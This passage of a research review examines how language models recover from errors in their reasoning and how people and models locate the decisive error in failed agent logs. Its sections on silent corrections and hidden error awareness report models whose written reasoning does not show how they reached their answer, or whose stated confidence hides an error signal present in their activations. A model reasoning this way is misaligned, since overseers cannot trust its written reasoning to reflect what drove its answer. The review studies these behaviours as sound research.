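Phan and colleagues take this as evidence of a hidden ability to detect errors, and they tested two other explanations. They changed the numbers and names in the GSM8K problems to check whether the models had memorised the answers, and the three R1 models still recovered in 69% to 72% of cases. They also hid the question to check whether the models were ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. Recovery fell, but only to between 41% and 67%.

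These tests make memorisation unlikely and show that the models can recover using only the trace. But the models may not have detected an error. The trace still contains the sum 3 + 4, so a model can get 7 by adding it again.

Better evidence that models detect errors comes from their internal activations. Phan and colleagues took the average difference between activations during recovered answers and during ordinary ones, and called it the critique vector. Adding it to Qwen3-4B's activations raised accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. On ProcessBench, where the errors are natural, adding the vector raised F1 at finding them by only about 2 points.

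A model's activations can also indicate an error that the model does not correct. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used activations to predict whether a trace was correct, scoring 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence was nearly the same for wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) as for correct ones (4.87). But the researchers could not use the signal in the activations to fix the errors.

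Responses also recover from wrong reasoning much less often when the errors are not planted. Phan and colleagues' counts imply that when a model's own reasoning on GSM8K reached a wrong conclusion, the response was right only 5% to 11% of the time. This is probably because the planted errors involve things these models do easily, such as adding 3 and 4, whereas their natural errors tend to come from things they find hard. The high recovery rates for planted errors are therefore probably a poor guide to how often models recover from their own mistakes.

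### Acknowledged and silent corrections

Han and colleagues planted longer and subtler errors. They had OpenAI's o3 write a flawed argument leading towards a particular wrong answer for each of 7,186 items in mathematics, code, logic, law and other subjects. Each of twelve open-weight models then continued from these arguments.

A judge, also o3, then recorded which answer each part of the output supported: the planted argument, the model's own reasoning, the explanation after the reasoning, and the final answer. When the supported answer changed from one part to the next, the judge counted the change as acknowledged if the later part identified the flaw. In one case, the planted argument gave 16 as the shortest distance, and the model pointed out that this was the square of the distance and changed the answer to 4. The judge's decisions about whether a model had identified the flaw matched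 people's decisions 93.8% of the time.

Where the unexplained changes occurred depended on the task and the model.

| Group | Straight after the planted argument | Between reasoning and explanation | At the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all models | 32% | 62% | 7% |
| Legal questions, all models | 77% | 11% | 13% |
| R1-Qwen-32B, all tasks | 12% | 63% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b, all tasks | 86% | 11% | 4% |

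In mathematics, most of these changes came after the reasoning had ended, as in the duck problem. On legal questions, the model usually abandoned the planted argument immediately, without identifying its flaw.

An unexplained change isn't always a correction. In the paper's own example of a silent correction, gpt-oss-20b ignored the planted argument on a question about an auction, started over, and chose another wrong option.

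Han and colleagues' best-known figure, that 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, is not a rate of silent correction. Their definition also counts an output as unfaithful if the planted argument changes neither the model's reasoning nor its answer, so a model that openly identifies the flaw and returns to its usual answer would count as unfaithful.

They treat a case as a sign of silent correction when the final answer differs from the model's normal one but the reasoning still supports the normal answer. Such cases made up 9.4% of the outputs that the planted argument changed in some way in mathematics, 4.5% in code, and about 2% or less in the other tasks. But this measure misses the duck problem, where the reasoning went wrong and the answer stayed right. Cases where only the reasoning changed, which are probably closer to what Phan and colleagues counted, made up 12.0% in mathematics.

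### Why silent corrections hide the location of an error

After a silent correction, the text contains a false step followed by sound work, with nothing to mark where the error stopped being live. Suppose that, in the counting example, the model writes that 4 numbers are in both lists, takes ten steps to check the multiples of 6, and then subtracts 8. The error was live when the model wrote it and no longer live at the subtraction. The ten steps in between don't show when that changed, because a model about to subtract 4 could have written the same steps. If a binary search tests a prefix that ends among those steps, the result depends on the checker's guess about what comes next.

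Rollouts replace that guess with a measurement. If most continuations subtract 8, the error has little influence on what follows. But rollouts can also mislead. One that reasons its way to $20 and then answers $18 counts as a success, so the prefix passes even though the reasoning from it is still wrong.

In a failed trace, a reader may also blame a silently corrected error for a failure that a later error caused, because the model never took back the false step and the final answer is wrong. Jia and colleagues' proposal to delete retracted claims doesn't help if the model never retracts the claim. Tracing back from the answer works better, because the 8 in the subtraction clearly doesn't come from the step where the model wrote 4. Restarting from a corrected step can then test whether the error mattered.

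A correction that appears only in the response is easy to detect by comparing the trace's conclusion with the final answer. Prompting the model to reconsider can move corrections into the trace. When Phan and colleagues added a single "Wait" after the planted error, R1-32B corrected more GSM8K problems in the trace, and the share it corrected only in the response fell from 74.0% to 30.3%. On MATH-500, however, that share rose slightly.

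### What recovery depends on

Von Recum and colleagues made the widest comparison. They took correct traces from nine open-weight models and changed them at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Some changes were false, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Others were irrelevant, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. The two harmless changes were a correct step by another model and a paraphrase of everything so far. Each model continued its own trace eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

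Most models recovered almost every time. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five planted wrong steps, separated by some of the models' own reasoning. Recovery took extra text, and a wrong step made the trace 9% to 32% longer for eight of the nine models.

Changes made earlier in the trace did more harm, though most models still recovered from them. A model 90% of the way through a correct trace already has plenty of sound work that contradicts a false step. Early on, it has much less, and more of the solution still depends on what comes next. This fits the weakness that Liao and colleagues found at the start of traces, but they used harder questions and replaced the whole opening, so position alone can't explain the size of their effect.

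False statements planted in the reasoning were no more damaging overall than the other changes. On mathematics, the most harmful change was the paraphrase, which was meant to introduce no errors. It removed many of the model's expressions of doubt, and the model continued in the same confident style. Doubt normally appeared in about 15% of sentences, but in only 8% after a paraphrase. Most other changes made the models express more doubt for the next few sentences. Recovery therefore seems to depend partly on whether the model keeps questioning its work. However, prompting it to do so by adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised the share of robust cases on logic problems by less than one percentage point.

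**Model.** Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's trace after a change 30% of the way through.

| Model that began the trace | Continued by R1-1.5B | Continued by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 65.3% | 97.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 67.1% | 99.3% |

Recovery depended far more on the model that continued the trace than on the one that began it. A larger model may therefore recover from a point where a small model cannot, and rollouts from a stronger model can place the point of no return much later in the trace.

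The high recovery rates in this study are for problems that all nine models had already solved. Liao and colleagues found much larger losses with their altered summaries on AIME problems. But recovery doesn't always fall as problems get harder. Qwen3-4B corrected the planted arithmetic error in the trace on 81.9% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 42.7% of the easier GSM8K problems. It may check its work more when a problem looks hard, though the experiment didn't test this. Recovery may also depend as much on how hard the error is to spot as on the difficulty of the problem.

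Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* that early errors typically carried through to the end in traces by OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model partway through reinforcement learning on GSM8K. This fits the poor recovery of the smallest model in von Recum and colleagues' study. But Misra and colleagues give no rate, and they made the observation while looking for common mistakes in traces with wrong answers. That group would exclude most traces in which the model recovered from an early error, because those would usually have ended correctly.

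## Tests of people and models searching for the decisive step

To test a search method directly, researchers need failed runs in which someone has already marked the decisive step. Most collections of such runs contain agent logs, not mathematical traces. The best known is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 logs of failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents take turns working on one question with tools such as a web browser. Of these logs, 126 come from teams of agents assembled by a program and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system built by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

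Who&When uses the counterfactual definition of the decisive step, with the later actions adjusted to fit the correction. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels, and they settled those by discussion. Their instructions differed slightly from the definition because they had to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake and then a step by that agent, which need not be the earliest decisive step.

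### Three ways to read a failed log

Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find the marked step in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model sees the log up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on, and stops at the first step it judges to be an error.
- Binary search: the model reads the log, says which half contains the most critical mistake, then gets only that half and repeats.

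The table gives results for GPT-4o, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Exact step, short logs | Exact step, long logs | Tokens per long log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% | None |
| All at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 87,720 |
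| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the responsible agent, but on short logs it found the exact step less often than random guessing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reading is best for finding the exact step, followed by binary search. The results on long logs barely support that ranking. There were only 58 long logs, and each method gave two to five correct answers in each setting, so one or two lucky choices could change the order.

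On long logs, reading the whole log came within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time, compared with 36% for binary search and 34% for step-by-step reading. A combined method, which first reads everything to choose an agent and then checks that agent's steps in order, found the exact step in 12.3% of long logs. It used about 149,000 tokens per log, more than any single method.

### What each method can see of a repair

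Unlike the binary search that tests prefixes, this one shows the model the whole log in the first call and asks which half contains the most critical mistake, so the model can see whether the agents repaired an early error. In trace B, the model repairs its step 4 mistake at step 9 and makes the decisive one at step 12, so a good judge would choose the second half.

In later calls, the judge may not see that a mistake was repaired. Suppose a log has 16 steps, with the decisive mistake at step 3 and an unrelated mistake at step 7 that an agent repairs at step 10. On the first call, a good judge picks steps 1 to 8. The second call shows only those eight steps, so both mistakes look uncorrected. If the one at step 7 looks more serious, the search ends at step 7. An error in work that the agents abandon at step 10 would mislead the judge in the same way. When the beginning of the log is cut off,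 the judge can't see earlier results, so a step that misquotes one of them looks correct.

This is an inference from the prompts. Zhang and colleagues did not mark repaired or unused errors, so their scores can't show how often such errors misled the search.

The paper's pseudocode describes another version, in which the judge sees only the first half of the current range and checks it for an error. That version would go wrong on trace B at the first call. Judging by the token counts, the experiment followed the prompts instead. Binary search used about twice as many tokens as a single reading, which is what showing the whole log, then a half, then a quarter, and so on would require.

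Step-by-step reading is the method most likely to mistake a repaired error for the decisive one, because it stops at the first step that looks wrong, before any later correction. It would return step 4 for both trace A and trace B.

### Following dependencies with newer models

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Defa* on all 184 logs with three newer models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max). They also tested their own method, DeFA, which traces how steps depend on one another. The ranges below cover the three models.

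| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% | 46.2–46.7% | 60.9–72.8% |
| Step by step | 41.3–46.7% | 22.3–27.2% | 41.3–41.8% | 59.2–60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9–64.1% | 31.5–37.5% | 44.6–49.5% | 60.9–64.7% |
| DeFA | 68.5–72.3% | 48.9–52.7% | 55.4–57.1% | 69.0–71.7% |

Binary search now clearly beats step-by-step reading. With GPT-4o, both had found the exact step in about 16% of all logs.

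The scores for reading everything at once rise oddly sharply, by about 30 percentage points, when a miss of one step is allowed. Miscounting may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues' original prompt has the model find the step number by counting entries from zero, whereas a program tracks the position in the other two methods. A model could therefore find the right mistake but report the number of an adjacent step. Allowing a miss of three steps is lenient for every method, because a guess near the middle of a ten-step log is within three steps of most of the log.

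DeFA works as follows:

1. A model finds the log's conventions, such as how a tool request is followed by its result, and an ordinary program uses them to link steps.
2. Long logs are split into segments. For each segment, the model sees the full text plus summaries of all the other segments.
3. The model adds links where a step uses something from an earlier one, such as a number or an instruction.
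4. It lists steps that may be errors, and traces where each one came from and whether later steps used, worsened or corrected it.
5. A final call compares the candidates and picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run.

The summaries in step 2 address the weakness of binary search described above, because a summary of a later segment can show that the agents corrected or abandoned something.

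In one log, the agents had to count the films common to two box-office rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the two lists at step 16, and the answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. The retrieved table had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent left it out and included the film in eleventh place. DeFA followed the links from step 19 to 16 to 12, found that the table retrieved there was correct, and attributed the error to step 16, which matches the human label.

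The method's accuracy seems to depend a lot on the links that show how errors spread. When Deng and colleagues removed those links but kept the same candidate steps, GLM-5.2's accuracy on exact steps fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Without either kind of dependency graph, it fell to 36.4%. The method's accuracy was 45.8% on logs of 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% on longer ones.

Planted errors were easier to find. Deng and colleagues also tested the methods on 300 text logs from Who&When Pro, a collection in which researchers insert errors at known places. Reading the whole log at once found the exact step 68.3% to 71.7% of the time, binary search 64.3% to 70.3%, and DeFA 76.3% to 80.3%. The two collections also differ in other ways, but the gap is another reason not to treat success on planted errors as a measure of success on natural ones.

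### When the label marks a repaired error

The human labels are uncertain. Wang and colleagues compared the origin of the failure with the step marked as decisive in 88 runs from Who&When. The origin was the same step in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 (by a median of 3 steps), and a later step in 11.

An origin earlier than the labelled step is compatible with the label, but the 11 later origins conflict with it. Wang and colleagues checked each of the 11 by hand and found that in most of them the labelled step was an error that the agents later repaired, while a different fault caused the failure. If they are right, some reference labels mark harmless errors, and a search method loses a point when it correctly ignores one.

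These cases may be rare, at up to one log in eight. The origin labels also came from a language model. Still, the two sets of labels match exactly in only 45% of logs, and DeFA matches the human labels about half the time, so some of the remaining gap may come from what the labels mean and how reliable they are, as well as from the limits of the search.

Wang and colleagues also found that a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the run in 26 of the 58 long logs. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. No method could locate this fault as an agent's error, but the human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. Scores on the long logs therefore partly measure whether a method blames the same agent as the annotators for a failure that a software crash at least helped to cause.

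### What the methods cost on long search runs

A larger test uses agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, collected 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight models. The runs averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens. For each run, an annotator marked the critical step and a span of nearby steps that would be equally acceptable. The critical step is the earliest decision that established the failure, so that correcting it would let a competent search find the right answer.

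The results below are for GPT-5.5, which was told that the answer was wrong but was not given the right answer. Costs are averages over 100 of the runs.

| Method | Exact step | Within accepted span | Model calls | Input tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 38.3% | 51.9% | 1.0 | 69,000 | 39 seconds |
| Step by step | 31.3% | 45.5% | 18.7 | 859,000 | 326 seconds |
| Binary search | 39.0% | 51.3% | 5.2 | 203,000 | 133 seconds |
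| SearchAuditor | 44.9% | 58.7% | 5.1 | 276,000 | 214 seconds |

Binary search was no more accurate than a single reading here, and it used three times as many tokens. The same was true with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, where the two methods differed by less than one percentage point in how often they found the exact step. Binary search helps when each test takes a lot of work and reading everything is impossible. Neither condition holds for a model that can read the whole run in one call, and each further call makes it reread part of the text. Step-by-step reading was the least accurate method and used the most tokens, as one would expect if it often stops too early.

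SearchAuditor reads the run three times in parallel. One reading is unrestricted, one works backwards from requirements of the question that the answer fails to meet, and one works forwards to find the first decision that set the run on the wrong path. A final call then compares the three reports with the text around each suspected step. On a sample of 300 runs, this method found the exact step 49.0% of the time, compared with 46.0% when all three readings were unrestricted. Using different kinds of reading therefore seems to work slightly better than repeating the same kind.

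Following dependencies probably takes about as much compute as these multi-call methods. DeFA averaged 8.7 calls per log on Who&When, but Deng and colleagues don't report token counts. Neither study tested both DeFA and SearchAuditor on the same runs.

The benchmark also leaves out the runs that are hardest to search. Liang and colleagues discarded runs in which several independent errors mattered about equally, because no single step could be called critical. Wang and colleagues did not exclude such runs, and 26 of the 95 in their sample had a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure.

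### Correcting the step and running again

All of these scores measure agreement with a label. A counterfactual test checks directly whether the suspected step mattered:

1. Keep the run up to the suspected step.
2. Replace the step with a corrected one, or discard it and let the model write another.
3. Let the model continue to a final answer, several times.
4. Do the same with the suspected step left in, and compare the success rates.

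Each test needs several reruns because models vary from one attempt to the next. If the correction raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5, a single pair of reruns will succeed with the correction and fail without it only 45% of the time. If the step is harmless and the chance of success is 0.3 either way, the same result will still occur 21% of the time. With 20 reruns of each kind, the first case gives about 10 successes with the correction and 2 without it, and the second gives about 6 with and 6 without.

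Testing more steps makes it more likely that at least one rerun will succeed by chance. When Liang and colleagues restarted 213 failed runs by the search agent Kimi-K2.6 from the beginning, 20 succeeded. If reruns from later points succeeded equally often, someone who changed 20 different steps, one per rerun, would see at least one success 86% of the time, even if none of the changes mattered.

More than one step can also truly pass the test. Suppose the probability of success in trace B is again 0.6 while the work is sound, 0.1 while the first error is unrepaired, and 0 from step 12 on. Discarding step 4 raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, because the model avoids that error and gets a new chance at everything after it, including step 12. Discarding step 12 raises it from 0 to 0.6. Both steps pass, so a rule that takes the earliest would choose step 4, the repaired error.

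Choosing the last step that passes would work for trace B but not for the counting example, where the decisive error is in step 4 but correcting the mistaken check in step 6 would also have saved the answer. The reruns show which steps changed the chance of success. To choose among those steps, someone still has to work out which error the final answer relies on.

Liang and colleagues used reruns to test whether their diagnoses were useful. They took failed runs on a separate set of questions, kept each one up to the suspected step, added advice on what to do differently, and let the agent continue.

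| What the agent got | Kimi-K2.6 runs fixed | Quest-35B runs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh start, with no advice | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| SearchAuditor's step, with a general hint to reconsider | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| The step and advice from reading everything at once | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| SearchAuditor's step and advice | 17.4% | 10.3% |

Restarting from the step SearchAuditor chose fixed fewer runs than starting over, unless the agent also got specific advice. Liang and colleagues suggest that keeping the earlier part of a failed run keeps the agent following the reasoning that misled it. The successful reruns are therefore evidence for the step and the advice together, and don't show that the step alone was right.

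### Models that locate their own errors

Two papers by overlapping teams at Meta and Columbia University apply the idea to a model's own reasoning. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models of 3 billion to 120 billion parameters write their reasoning one step at a time. If the final answer didn't match the answer key, the model had to name its first faulty step. The program then cut the trace just before that step and let the model continue from there. This repeated until the answer was right or the attempts ran out.

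This gave what the paper calls a self-correction lift of 15% to 31%. Some of that would have come from extra attempts alone, since the process stops as soon as an attempt matches the answer key. In a fairer comparison, the procedure led to 34% more corrections with marked steps than on the same text without them, where the model had to quote the faulty passage.

To measure how well the models located their errors, Samanta and colleagues had three Claude models independently mark the first faulty step. They took the step that at least two chose as the reference, or the median if all three differed. All three agreed in 68% of cases and were within two steps of each other in 86%. Among the models being tested, the larger ones' choices clustered around the reference, while the smaller ones more often chose a later step.

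A restart from the reference step or earlier leaves an error-free prefix. Models chose such a restart point 36% to 90% of the time when steps were marked and 17% to 67% of the time when they were not, depending on the model. Restarts from error-free prefixes reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as the others. In one example, the model first restarted from a step after its first mistake and failed again, then restarted from the first mistake and succeeded.

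The factor of 2.7 may overstate the value of finding the right step, because errors in easy problems are probably easier to both find and fix. A clean prefix is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that always chose step 1 would always get one. Samanta and colleagues partly address this by noting that the larger models' choices were close to the reference, not just early.

The second paper gives a better comparison with chance. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained models on several continuations from one point in a failed attempt. Training worked consistently better when the model chose the point by looking for its first error than when the program chose it at random. Clean prefixes again led to more correct answers, this time nearly twice as many. The model's choices therefore help identify where an attempt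 can be improved, even if some of the chosen steps are not the decisive error.

The task in both papers is to find the first faulty step, which is a reasonable target for short solutions without much self-correction. In a long trace, the model may have repaired that step a line later. Restarting there is safe, but it discards all the sound work that followed and gives the model a largely new attempt, so a success is weak evidence of why the original trace failed.

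Without an answer key, the model also has to decide whether its answer is wrong. In Samanta and colleagues' first paper, self-checking led models to correct 10.8% of wrong answers and to replace 3.9% of right answers with wrong ones.

### People looking for errors

There is less evidence on people, and most of it concerns shorter or simpler texts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects long solutions and arguments in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the invented language Lojban, with expert notes on their errors. For some of these texts, it also measures how well other experts could judge whether the text was sound and describe the same flaw as the notes.

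| Material | Judged soundness correctly | Described the same flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 57.7% | 34.4% |
| Explanations of whether a program works | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Explanations with the right verdict but faulty reasoning | Not measured | 26.4% |
| Legal arguments, sentence by sentence | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Surgical arguments, sentence by sentence | 91.1% | 84.6% |
| Arguments about Lojban grammar, sentence by sentence | 92.3% | 86.7% |

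The surgical figures come from a majority vote of three clinicians, and the others from single experts.

Programmers nearly always knew whether an explanation was sound, but often gave a different reason from the one in the reference. They did worst when the explanation reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. Language models also did badly on those explanations, and the judges of the physics solutions had the same trouble when the final answer was correct.

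The low figures don't necessarily mean that the experts were wrong, because a text can have several flaws and a language model decided whether two descriptions matched. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the programming task may be ambiguous even for skilled readers. The physicists who labelled the physics solutions often disagreed about where the error was.

Part of the collection is closer to the task of locating a step, including 191 flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions. Experts marked the first error in each solution and tried to make it subtle enough to fool a non-specialist. But the paper's expert baseline for these solutions comes from a language model that had both the correct and the flawed solution, so it doesn't measure how well people find the step.

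The layout of a trace can affect how easily people find an error. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six layouts. The solutions averaged about four steps, and some contained one planted error.

| Layout | Found the planted error | Flagged a sound solution | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
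| Subproblems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan followed by solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template filled in for the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People were best at finding the error in plain step-by-step reasoning, although slightly more of them preferred a plan followed by a solution. With the plan, they found it little more than half the time and raised more than twice as many false alarms.

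Each person looked for errors in only one problem, so each figure rests on few judgements. People saw their problem in all six layouts, some with an error and some without, and could have found the error by comparing them. Lim and colleagues also couldn't plant errors in every layout for one of the three kinds of question, so the layouts were not tested on exactly the same material. The result is still a good reason not to choose a format for reviewers by asking which one they like.

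Finding one error among four steps is also far easier than finding the decisive one among hundreds, some of which correct others. Neither of these studies used such traces or tested people searching by bisection. The Who&When annotators read logs of up to 130 steps, but Zhang and colleagues let them read as they liked and didn't compare methods. These studies therefore don't show whether bisection saves a person time on a self-correcting trace, or how often it leads them to a repaired error. Researchers could find out by taking failed traces whose decisive and repaired errors they already know, and having one group of people read them from the top, another bisect them, and a third work back from the answer.
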